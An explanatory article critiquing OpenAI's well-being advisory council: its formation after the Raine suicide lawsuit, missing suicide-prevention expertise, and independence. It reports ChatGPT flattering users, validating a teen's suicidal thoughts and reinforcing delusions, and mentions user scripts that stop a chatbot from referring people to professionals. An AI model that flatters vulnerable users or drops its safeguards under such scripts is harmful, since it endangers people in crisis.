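# Criticism of OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

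## What is the council, and why did OpenAI form it?

The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is a group of outside researchers and clinicians who advise OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, on how its products affect users' well-being. OpenAI named the first eight members on 14 October 2025. They give nonbinding advice on ChatGPT and Sora, the company's video-generating app.

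Critics began objecting the same day. Much of their criticism depends on the order of events in the summer and autumn of 2025. That sequence was more complicated than reporters tended to suggest when they described a single step from a lawsuit over a teenager's death to a panel of experts.

### An advisory group without a name

OpenAI first mentioned the council publicly on 4 August 2025, in a blog post titled *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). Most of the post concerns healthy use of the chatbot, but in two sentences near the end, the company mentions that it is putting together a group of expert advisers from mental health, youth development, and human-computer interaction. The post does not give the group a name.

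In the same early August post, OpenAI gave some of its reasons for wanting such a group and acknowledged a problem with how its models responded to distressed users. An update earlier in the year had made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of what would help them, and the company had withdrawn the update. Its GPT-4o model had also at times failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though OpenAI called these cases rare. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and it reported that more than 90 physicians had already helped it write rubrics, or scoring guides, for judging how its models handle long, complicated conversations.

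### The Raine lawsuit

Three weeks later, on 26 August, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. According to the BBC's *Parents of teenager who took his own life sue OpenAI*, theirs was the first wrongful-death suit against the company.

Adam started using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. Within a few months, his parents say, he was confiding in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, and bypassed its own safety-testing protocols to release GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In the press release *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), Tech Justice Law Project, one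 of the family's legal teams, says the lawyers expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to releasing GPT-4o. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the legal claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines want damages and a court order to prevent similar deaths.

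These are one side's allegations. OpenAI first offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the filing. In November 2025, it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

On the day of the suit, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It gives the example of a person who mentions suicidal intent and gets a hotline number, as intended, but after many more messages gets an answer that the safeguards should have stopped. The admission is relevant to the Raines' case because they describe months of conversation. The post also mentions the advisory group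 again, still without a name.

On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan and introduced the "Expert Council on Well-Being and AI", which the company said it had begun convening earlier in the year. The plan also included parental controls within a month and a system for passing some sensitive conversations to "reasoning" models, which spend longer working through the context before they reply. OpenAI had found in tests that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently.

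### Pressure from officials

The Raine case was the best known of several. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* listed others from the same few weeks, including that of a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reportedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. In late August, a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other technology companies about children's safety with chatbots. On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI separately.

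OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in the second letter the two officials argued that its charitable mission obliges it to deploy AI safely. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* quotes their warning that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency, then ordered OpenAI and six other companies on 11 September to hand over information about their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). The inquiry concerned chatbots that users treat as companions, such as friends or confidants. The FTC did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. It used its 6(b) power, which lets it run wide-ranging studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose.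 But it asked pointed questions about how each company makes money from user engagement, tests for harm before and after a product's release, and reduces harm to children. A company facing such questions has an obvious use for a panel of experts on children and mental health, though the panel may serve other purposes too.

On 16 September, Adam's father told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony that ChatGPT had spent months coaching his son towards suicide (Raine, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Two days later, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, demanded documents on chatbot policy from OpenAI and four other companies (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

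By 23 September Bonta had spoken with Altman and other OpenAI leaders, and he said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions since the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September. When a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the teenager's account automatically gets stricter limits on content such as graphic material and sexual or violent roleplay. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is off limits, or switch off features such as voice, memory and image generation. A separate alert system looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained people reviews them and contacts the parents if they see signs of acute distress, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledges that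 the system will sometimes raise false alarms, and that a determined user can get around the content limits.

In the same post, OpenAI described its plans for age prediction, an automated estimate of whether a user is under 18. Parental controls only help families who set them up, whereas age prediction would let ChatGPT apply teenage settings by itself. OpenAI promised to apply those settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

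On 13 October, the day before OpenAI named the council's members, California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), the law requires companies to have protocols for identifying and responding to suicidal thoughts, and to report to the state how often they send users crisis-center notifications. Outside experts could still advise OpenAI on how to handle suicidal users, but the company could no longer choose whether to have a protocol in California.

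### Did the lawsuit bring the council about?

Press coverage probably left many readers thinking that OpenAI formed the council in response to outside pressure. Belanger's article for the technology site Ars Technica, *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* (2025), opened with the lawsuit and described OpenAI as "scrambling" ever since to make its chatbot safer. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) attributed the council to growing criticism of the harm that AI advice might do, especially to young people.

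OpenAI announced on 4 August that it was convening an advisory group, and the Raines sued on 26 August, so the idea that the suit prompted OpenAI to seek one is wrong if taken literally. OpenAI says that earlier in 2025 it had informally consulted many of the people who later joined.

The suit is still relevant. Before it, the group was an unnamed item at the end of a blog post. A week after it, the group had a title and a published role. Six weeks after that, with a federal inquiry open and a Senate hearing just held, it had eight named members and its own announcement. OpenAI also says it broadened its search for experts as it formalized the arrangement. Judging from the dates, OpenAI most likely wanted this kind of advice anyway, and the pressure of that autumn made the council more formal and much more public than it would otherwise have been. Critics should therefore be careful about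 calling the council purely a response to litigation, and OpenAI's defenders can't cite the August post as proof that the suit had no effect.

### The eight members

The original members were:

- **David Bickham**, head of research at Boston Children's Hospital's Digital Wellness Lab and an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School, who studies social media and young people's mental health.
- **Mathilde Cerioli**, chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI and children, who works on children's cognitive and emotional development.
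- **Munmun De Choudhury**, professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech, who uses computational methods to study how online technologies affect mental health.
- **Tracy Dennis-Tiwary**, professor of psychology at Hunter College and co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics, who creates digital games for mental health.
- **Sara Johansen**, founder of Stanford University's Digital Mental Health Clinic, who works on digital technology and mental health.
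- **David Mohr**, professor at Northwestern University and director of its Center for Behavioral Intervention Technologies, who studies how technology can help prevent and treat depression and anxiety.
- **Andrew Przybylski**, professor of human behavior and technology at the University of Oxford, who studies how internet use relates to well-being.
- **Robert K. Ross**, a former pediatrician and former head of The California Endowment, a health foundation, whose field is public health and philanthropy.

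OpenAI has since edited its announcement, which now lists six people, without Johansen and Przybylski.

### What the members do

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's job as advising the company, asking it questions and helping define what healthy interactions with AI should look like for people of all ages. The company promises regular check-ins on its approach and recurring meetings on harder subjects, such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations and what guardrails would help. The council had met once before the announcement, in person, the previous week. Members heard about OpenAI's current work and met the teams they would advise. Some early discussions covered what well-being consists of and how ChatGPT might add to it.

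In September, OpenAI described a more ambitious role for the council. It expected the council to help it define and measure well-being, set priorities, and design future safeguards. The council would also advise on "product, research, and policy decisions," though OpenAI said it remained accountable for its choices. Given that description, it would be hard to argue that a major change in what ChatGPT may discuss with users fell outside the council's role.

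OpenAI's announcement gave one concrete example of the members' influence, the parental controls. Before the council formally started, individual members helped OpenAI decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments shaped the tone of those messages. This work was useful but fairly narrow. It shows that OpenAI listened to some members on the details of a feature it had already decided to build, but not how it would respond if eight experts thought a feature was a bad idea.

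### The Global Physician Network

OpenAI also consults the Global Physician Network (later also written "Global Physicians Network") on health. This is a much larger group of doctors that is easy to confuse with the council. In September 2025 OpenAI said the network had more than 250 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Some of their work was unrelated to mental health, such as contributing to tests of how well AI systems handle medical questions. But more than 90 of them, including psychiatrists, pediatricians and general practitioners, had contributed to research on how ChatGPT should behave in mental-health contexts.

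Roughly, the council discusses the broad approach, including what counts as healthy use, while a smaller group of mental-health clinicians and researchers within the network helps shape the models' behavior and policies and tests how ChatGPT responds in realistic situations. OpenAI lists crisis intervention among the fields this group's work covers. If a user in danger gets a better answer from ChatGPT than they would have in early 2025, the network probably contributed more to that than the council did. But the network's members are mostly anonymous to the public, and the criticism was directed at the council, whose members are named.

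Critics objected that the council included no specialist in suicide prevention, even though a suicide had done more than anything else to put ChatGPT's safety in the news. They also questioned its independence, because OpenAI chose the members and could ignore their advice. The timing also seemed to contradict the council's purpose, because on the day OpenAI named the members, Altman announced that the company would relax ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults.

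## Did the council lack the expertise it most needed?

OpenAI named the council seven weeks after the Raine family sued over their son's suicide, but it did not describe any of the eight members as a specialist in suicide prevention. Leaving out that specialty looks odd after such a lawsuit, even if the members are excellent.

ICT&health, drawing on Ars Technica's coverage, also reported that more than forty experts had insisted the month before on involving people with experience in suicide prevention. Some critics had therefore asked for this expertise before OpenAI named any of the council's members.

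### How many users are at risk?

Thirteen days after announcing the council, OpenAI published figures that made the omission look worse. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare and gave no headcount. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, because more than 800 million were using ChatGPT each week. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly use at more than one billion people, and the same share of one billion would be 1.5 million.

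These numbers are rough. OpenAI warned that it has to accept some false positives in detection, and compared the problem to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real case. The system presumably misses people too, especially those who hide what they are planning.

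The figures also don't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. Many people have suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on ChatGPT being the cause. Even if three-quarters of the 1.2 million were false alarms, 300,000 people a week would be telling ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intentions. It is hard to think of a well-being problem on which the council needed expertise more.

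### What would a specialist add?

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to discuss methods with suicidal users and to give them the number of a crisis line. These measures may not be enough. ChatGPT recommended 988, the US crisis line, to Sophie Rottenberg, who later died by suicide, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that AI tools do not connect people at risk to the right kind of help. According to new research in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources.

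Much of the difficulty comes after the chatbot has recognized the danger, and specialists have detailed views about that stage. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviews Ursula Whiteside for Psychiatric Times. Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit and has had suicidal thoughts herself, describes an acute crisis as a kind of tunnel vision that often eases within days or even hours. She says a chatbot should therefore first find out whether someone is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go. If the crisis is acute, it should aim to get the person through the next ten minutes, connect them to 988, and offer calming steps while they are on the line. It should never discuss methods, because keeping people away from their preferred method is among the most effective forms of prevention.

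A general expert on technology and well-being could easily miss some of Whiteside's other points. One is that chatbots should avoid phrases that romanticize suicide, such as "going home". Another is that suicidal people share scripts online that instruct a chatbot to act as their therapist and never refer them to a professional. A safeguard therefore has to work even when a user has deliberately tried to switch it off.

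Whiteside's coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience had also written to OpenAI and other chatbot companies. It praised parental controls and age prediction but considered them far from sufficient, and urged developers to use decades of evidence on suicide prevention. This may be the appeal by more than forty experts that ICT&health mentioned, but neither account has enough detail to confirm that.

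The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* goes further into product design. The foundation works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults. Its letter is undated and lists no signatories, but it cites a report from 2025. The letter calls disclaimers and redirects insufficient and criticizes systems that shut out suicidal users. The foundation wants chatbots to take a young person through a safety plan during the conversation, hand them over to a crisis service, and check in 24 to 72 hours later, because similar follow-up has reduced suicide attempts. It also wants companies to publish how often users reached 988 or made a safety plan.

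That last request shows what a specialist might change. OpenAI's published tests mostly measure whether ChatGPT's reply was acceptable, while the Jed Foundation also wants to know what the person did next.

Some of these proposals are debatable. A chatbot that checks in two days after a crisis has to keep a record of it, which raises privacy questions, and the check-in also brings the user back to the chatbot. An adviser who knew the evidence could have helped OpenAI weigh such trade-offs.

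### What did the members know about suicide?

The objection accurately describes how OpenAI presented the members, but it is overstated if it implies that they knew nothing about the subject.

Munmun De Choudhury has published research on detecting suicidal ideation in social media posts, which is close to one of OpenAI's hardest technical problems, recognizing risk from what a person types. David Mohr's work on treating depression and anxiety through technology is also relevant, though less directly. Sara Johansen trained as a psychiatrist, according to an older Stanford HAI profile, *Sara Johansen*, and psychiatric training ordinarily includes assessing suicidal patients.

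Others worked further from the subject. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* lists eight of Andrew Przybylski's publications, on topics such as video games, screen time and Facebook. None of the titles mentions suicide, though he has published more than 100 papers.

The fairest version of the criticism is that the council had some research and clinical knowledge close to suicide prevention, but no member whose main job was preventing suicide. Researching how to detect suicidal language, treating suicidal patients and running a crisis service are different kinds of work. A detection researcher can tell OpenAI how to find more of the people at risk, while someone from a crisis line knows what happens when a frightened person gets a phone number and doesn't want to call it. OpenAI's descriptions of the members mention no crisis-line experience.

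### Where else did OpenAI look?

OpenAI's reply was that it also took advice on crisis intervention from the Global Physician Network.

OpenAI said in late October 2025 that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from the network had helped with its mental-health research over the previous few months. Some wrote ideal responses to difficult prompts, and others rated the safety of answers from different models. In challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. In a separate automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5.

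These are OpenAI's own tests, judged against its own definition of a good answer. They use deliberately hard cases, so they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed on 71–77% of responses, so for roughly one in four, the result depended on who was judging. It therefore matters how many of the 170 clinicians specialized in suicide, and OpenAI did not give a number.

In September 2025, OpenAI said it was adding experts to the network in areas such as eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health, but did not mention suicide prevention. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) said that the network's psychiatrists and psychologists included people with expertise in suicide prevention and self-harm. They had advised on "safety summaries", short notes that let ChatGPT consider warning signs from earlier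 conversations. The experts helped decide when the system should write a note, how much of the past it should cover, and how long ChatGPT should use it. In internal tests on risk spread across several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. This is the best evidence for OpenAI's side, because it shows specialists influencing an important feature.

In March, probably of 2026, OpenAI also took part in a two-day workshop on suicide prevention and self-injury. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with outside groups, held the workshop at OpenAI's office. Its paper *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* lists Anthropic, Meta, the American Psychological Association, Mental Health America, and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts among the participants. They discussed whether a chatbot should keep talking to a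 user in crisis, and whether it should do more than link to a crisis line. Partnership on AI planned a standing advisory group and three to five recommended practices.

The workshop supports OpenAI's case less than the physician network's work does. Partnership on AI convened it for the whole industry, and also argues in its account of the workshop that companies' internal testing cannot replace independent oversight.

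OpenAI's work with the APA is broader still. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) covers support for young people in distress, but many of its specific plans are for guidance aimed at parents, clinicians and school psychologists.

### Trusted Contact

The clearest case of the council and these other advisers working on the same suicide-related product is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began releasing on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

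1. An adult user chooses one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept. The feature does nothing until they do.
3. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first, and suggests ways to begin.
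4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or in-app alert asking them to check in. The alert gives the general reason but no details of the chat.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

This is much closer to what the suicide-prevention specialists wanted than a hotline number alone, because it involves someone the user already trusts. But it only helps people who set it up beforehand, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warned that the setup may be hard for someone already in crisis. An hour is quick for human review, but it is a long time if Whiteside is right that the next ten minutes matter most. In the meantime, the user has only ChatGPT's encouragement and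 the crisis lines it suggests.

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said the company was "working closely" with experts from the council and the physician network on the feature. The May announcement says that both groups informed the work. Neither post describes a suggestion that a council member made or a decision that changed as a result. The announcement quotes De Choudhury only as saying that the feature is encouraging.

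OpenAI had already listed connections to trusted contacts among its priorities on 2 September 2025, six weeks before it named the council's members. One of the people it had consulted informally may have suggested the idea, but there is no public evidence of that.

In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of failures in the related alerts for parents. Individual members advised on how to word such alerts, but that is no reason to blame them for the failures. Still, a person with crisis-service experience might have pressed OpenAI on what happens when an alert does not arrive.

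### Does outside advice fill the empty seat?

That depends on what worried the critics. If they feared that OpenAI was designing ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users without specialist help, the company had a decent answer, at least by May 2026. A clinician who rates hundreds of replies probably does more for a user in danger than a council member who attends occasional meetings.

But the council had a broader role than the clinicians, whom OpenAI asked mainly to judge answers and advise on particular safeguards. A suicide-prevention specialist on the council could have asked whether a planned feature was worth the risk at all, or argued for measuring what happens to users after a crisis conversation.

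The other consultations therefore reduce the practical harm of the omission, but they don't explain it. OpenAI was able to find clinicians with crisis experience for its network. Nothing about the council's role made such a clinician a poor fit, and adding one more member would have taken little effort.

### From eight listed members to six

By June 2026, OpenAI had removed Johansen and Przybylski from the list of members in its announcement, which no longer described the council as an eight-person group. The page is still dated October 2025 and does not mention the change. OpenAI has not publicly explained the change and does not appear to have announced any new members.

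On 6 August 2026, OpenAI identified Johansen as its head of mental health and well-being product policy, but did not say when she had started or mention the council. Przybylski's Oxford Internet Institute profile, which includes an item from 18 December 2025, still describes him as a council member. Neither page shows when or why the two names came off the list.

Johansen, the only psychiatrist among the original eight members, is no longer listed. Of the six people still listed, the only medical doctor is Ross, the former pediatrician.

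## How independent is a council that OpenAI chose?

A council with the right specialists would still be of limited use if its members felt unable to object, or if OpenAI could ignore them without anyone noticing. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, told the news site Decrypt that it had doubts about the council's independence.

Critics who question the council's independence tend to conflate three separate issues: whether members are free to say what they think, whether OpenAI has to act on it, and whether the public finds out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that members unanimously opposed adult mode in January 2026. This suggests that they were willing to disagree with the company, but it doesn't show that the company had to act on their objections.

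### Could OpenAI bend the members' judgment?

Corporate capture occurs when a company's money, access or choice of people sways outside experts towards its interests. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) applied the idea to academic research on fair and accountable algorithms, drawing on medicine and public health, where researchers have long worried about companies that fund evaluations of their own products. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared big technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It argued that a company can look for academics who are already receptive and influence which questions they study, without bribing anyone.

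Capture is therefore hard to prove or rule out from outside. An expert who sincerely agrees with OpenAI looks the same whether or not OpenAI picked that person for agreeing. But outsiders can still examine what is known about each likely route to capture.

OpenAI selected every member, but it did not choose only optimists. Belanger reported that David Mohr had said in 2024 that there were still too many ways an AI therapist could "go off the rails". Tracy Dennis-Tiwary wrote the same year that using such unreliable technology among children and other vulnerable people was "of immense ethical concern". Other members were more hopeful. Munmun De Choudhury said in April 2025 that for people without human connection, a bond with a machine can be better than nothing, and Andrew Przybylski had co-authored a 2023 study disputing that internet access has broadly harmed mental health. OpenAI may still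 have chosen people who would rather improve a chatbot than campaign against it, which is sensible in an adviser but also convenient for OpenAI.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI pays the members. Belanger described them as experts whom OpenAI "hired", but may have used the word loosely. When OpenAI announced the council, it did not mention pay, contracts or confidentiality, or say whether members may publish what they learn. It could settle these questions with a short statement. A modest fee for attending meetings would be normal and probably wouldn't trouble many people, but a large consulting contract would.

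Members' own papers reveal a little about their ties to OpenAI. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a November paper on the risks of relationships with AI companions, lists De Choudhury's council membership in its conflict-of-interest statement. The statement does not mention pay. A Google research award helped fund the work, so the paper has ties to two competing AI companies.

Some researchers outside the council have made fuller disclosures. Two contributors to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) declared that OpenAI funds some of their other mental-health research but had no role in this study. The paper analyzes 185 reports from real users, and OpenAI's funding evidently did not keep the two researchers from studying a subject unflattering to a chatbot company.

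OpenAI has put more money into the field since it formed the council. In December 2025, it offered up to $2 million for independent studies and received more than 1,000 applications (OpenAI, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). It told applicants that a panel of internal researchers and experts would choose among them (OpenAI, 2025). A company that helps fund research about itself can affect which questions get studied, even if it never interferes with the results. No link between these grants and a council member has come to light.

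For people who study chatbots, access may matter more than money. Many of them would like to see how ChatGPT works and be heard by the people who can change it. OpenAI controls both, and an adviser who becomes a nuisance could lose them. The prospect of a job could also influence advisers. Sara Johansen, one of the council's original eight members, now leads OpenAI's product policy on mental health and well-being. Nothing suggests that this prospect affected Johansen's advice, and hiring someone who knows the subject is reasonable. Still, companies that take independence seriously usually have a rule about such moves, and OpenAI has not published one for the council.

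Finally, OpenAI benefited from the reputations of eight respected people as soon as it announced the council, which had met only once. One of the eight, Robert Ross, had been in a similar position before. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* lists him among the advisers on a commission that OpenAI set up in April 2025 to guide its nonprofit's charitable work. At the time, Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the commission might have more to do with winning public support for freeing the for-profit business from the nonprofit's control.

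The commission's actions suggest that Ross is more independent than that history implies. Its members decided early on not to interact with Sam Altman at all, so as to stay independent, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight*. They then asked for more of the oversight that OpenAI had been trying to loosen, which would have given OpenAI good reason not to choose Ross if it wanted a compliant adviser.

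Some of OpenAI's critics also have ties to the company. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, helped advise OpenAI on its parental controls, according to Consumer Reports. But Robbie Torney, who works on AI at Common Sense Media, warned in the same article that savvy teenagers can easily get around the controls. Ties like these are a reason to ask for disclosure, but they don't show that anyone is biased.

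### Why would an expert agree to join?

Georgia Tech's *Professor to Advise OpenAI on Improving Well-Being Through ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI invited De Choudhury because of her knowledge of how digital resources affect young people's mental health.

Mathilde Cerioli has explained why she works with AI companies in general, but not why she joined this council. For her report *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), she first asked companies and their product teams what they found most urgent and difficult about teenagers' use of AI. They wanted to know how human a chatbot should seem, how often it should remind users that it isn't a person, and what it should do when someone discloses suicidal thoughts. She says she started with them because they are the people who can make changes. She also argues that companies release AI systems faster than developmental science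 can produce long-term evidence, so consulting experts is an efficient way to inform decisions made before that evidence exists.

This method does let companies choose the opening questions, which a skeptic would say is close to what Abdalla and Abdalla warned about. But the experts Cerioli consulted changed the companies' framing, because they thought the separate questions about features were mostly parts of a larger problem. Teenagers learn to handle disagreement and rejection by experiencing them with other people, and a chatbot that is always available and agreeable may reduce that experience. Cerioli also warns that if companies treat engagement as a measure of value, they gain an incentive to make chatbots more agreeable and more like companions. She published this criticism of how companies like OpenAI might make money in March 2026, while she was on OpenAI's council, which is fairly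 good evidence that at least one member still says what she thinks.

### Does OpenAI have to follow the advice?

It does not, and OpenAI made that clear before it had named a single member.

There is a decent case for leaving the council without a veto. The members have other jobs and do not run the product. If they could veto a feature, OpenAI could also blame them when a feature they had approved hurt someone. Leaving the decision with the company makes it clear whom to sue or regulate. Engineers may also be more willing to show unfinished work to advisers who can't block it, and advice is easiest to follow at that stage.

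OpenAI's own example of this is the members' early help with the parental controls and the tone of the alerts to parents. Early access probably did matter there, but OpenAI consulted those people individually, so the example is not evidence of how it treats the council's collective advice.

The advice to make the message kinder also cost OpenAI almost nothing to follow, whereas getting the message to parents quickly takes staff. Common Sense Media tested the alerts in November 2025 by sending ChatGPT explicit messages about suicide and self-harm. According to Torney in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, warnings took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours to reach the parent's account, and some never came. Torney said improving the system would take investment and more human moderators. A better test of nonbinding advice would be a case in which members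 asked OpenAI to spend heavily or give up a product it wanted to sell.

### How do other oversight bodies compare?

Technology companies have tried several ways of letting outsiders into their decisions.

| Body | Who chose the members | Power | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI | Advice only | Mentions in OpenAI's posts |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI, with members who sit on its board | Can delay or halt a release | Little, because its proceedings are confidential |
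| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta picked the co-chairs, who helped pick the rest | Binding rulings on individual posts, advice on policy | Its rulings and Meta's responses |
| Axon's former AI ethics board | Axon | Advice only | The board's reports |

The Safety and Security Committee is the most awkward comparison for OpenAI, because the company has given it power that the council lacks. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can block the release of systems it finds unsafe. Kolter told O'Brien that the panel's concerns include the effects of AI models on people's mental health. OpenAI therefore can't argue that binding oversight of well-being is unworkable, because this committee already provides some. California and Delaware also backed the committee by making Kolter's oversight a key part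 of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025.

The committee has gained power but has not become more independent in every respect. Altman stepped down from it in 2024, but in 2025 its other three members also sat on OpenAI's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined both the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's sharper critics, was cautiously optimistic about Kolter but said the new commitments could turn out to be just "words on paper".

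Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further to separate its Oversight Board from its own budget. It put an initial $130 million into a trust that funds the Board, so that Meta's managers couldn't simply cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. The Board can overrule Meta on whether a particular post stays up. It can only make recommendations on wider policy, but Meta has to respond to them publicly. OpenAI could also commit to responding publicly to its council's recommendations without giving up any control over its products.

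Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an advisory board with no more formal power than OpenAI's council. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the twelve board members resigned and published their reasons, and Axon paused the project. The board's nonbinding advice had some influence because members could resign and publicly explain why. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's advisers could do the same, since their terms aren't public.

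OpenAI has written such terms for other outside experts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside organizations that will evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. It set out protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosure, cooling-off periods, dispute resolution and publication of findings. Assessors who examine unreleased models on site probably need stricter rules than advisers who attend meetings, but a short version would suit the council. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* introduced a panel on AI results in mathematics. The company called that panel "independent", a word it did not use in its announcement of the well-being council.

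### What can the public check?

When OpenAI introduced the council, it promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work". It does not appear to have since published a list of the council's recommendations or said which ones it rejected.

This weakens the best argument for nonbinding advice, which is that it keeps responsibility with the company. Outsiders can't hold OpenAI responsible if they don't know when it overruled its experts. Secrecy is arguably a bigger flaw in the council than its lack of a veto. If OpenAI had to publish the advice it rejected, along with its reasons, it would still make the final decision, but parents, journalists and attorneys general could read why.

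ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI released on 18 August 2026, shows how little outsiders can currently learn about the advice OpenAI receives. Users get this version automatically if the age-prediction system judges them to be under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. It has stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and its new guidelines say ChatGPT should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits "guidance from experts" for the principles behind these protections, but does not identify the experts. Council members may well have been among them, but parents have no way to find out, or to learn whether the experts wanted stronger protections.

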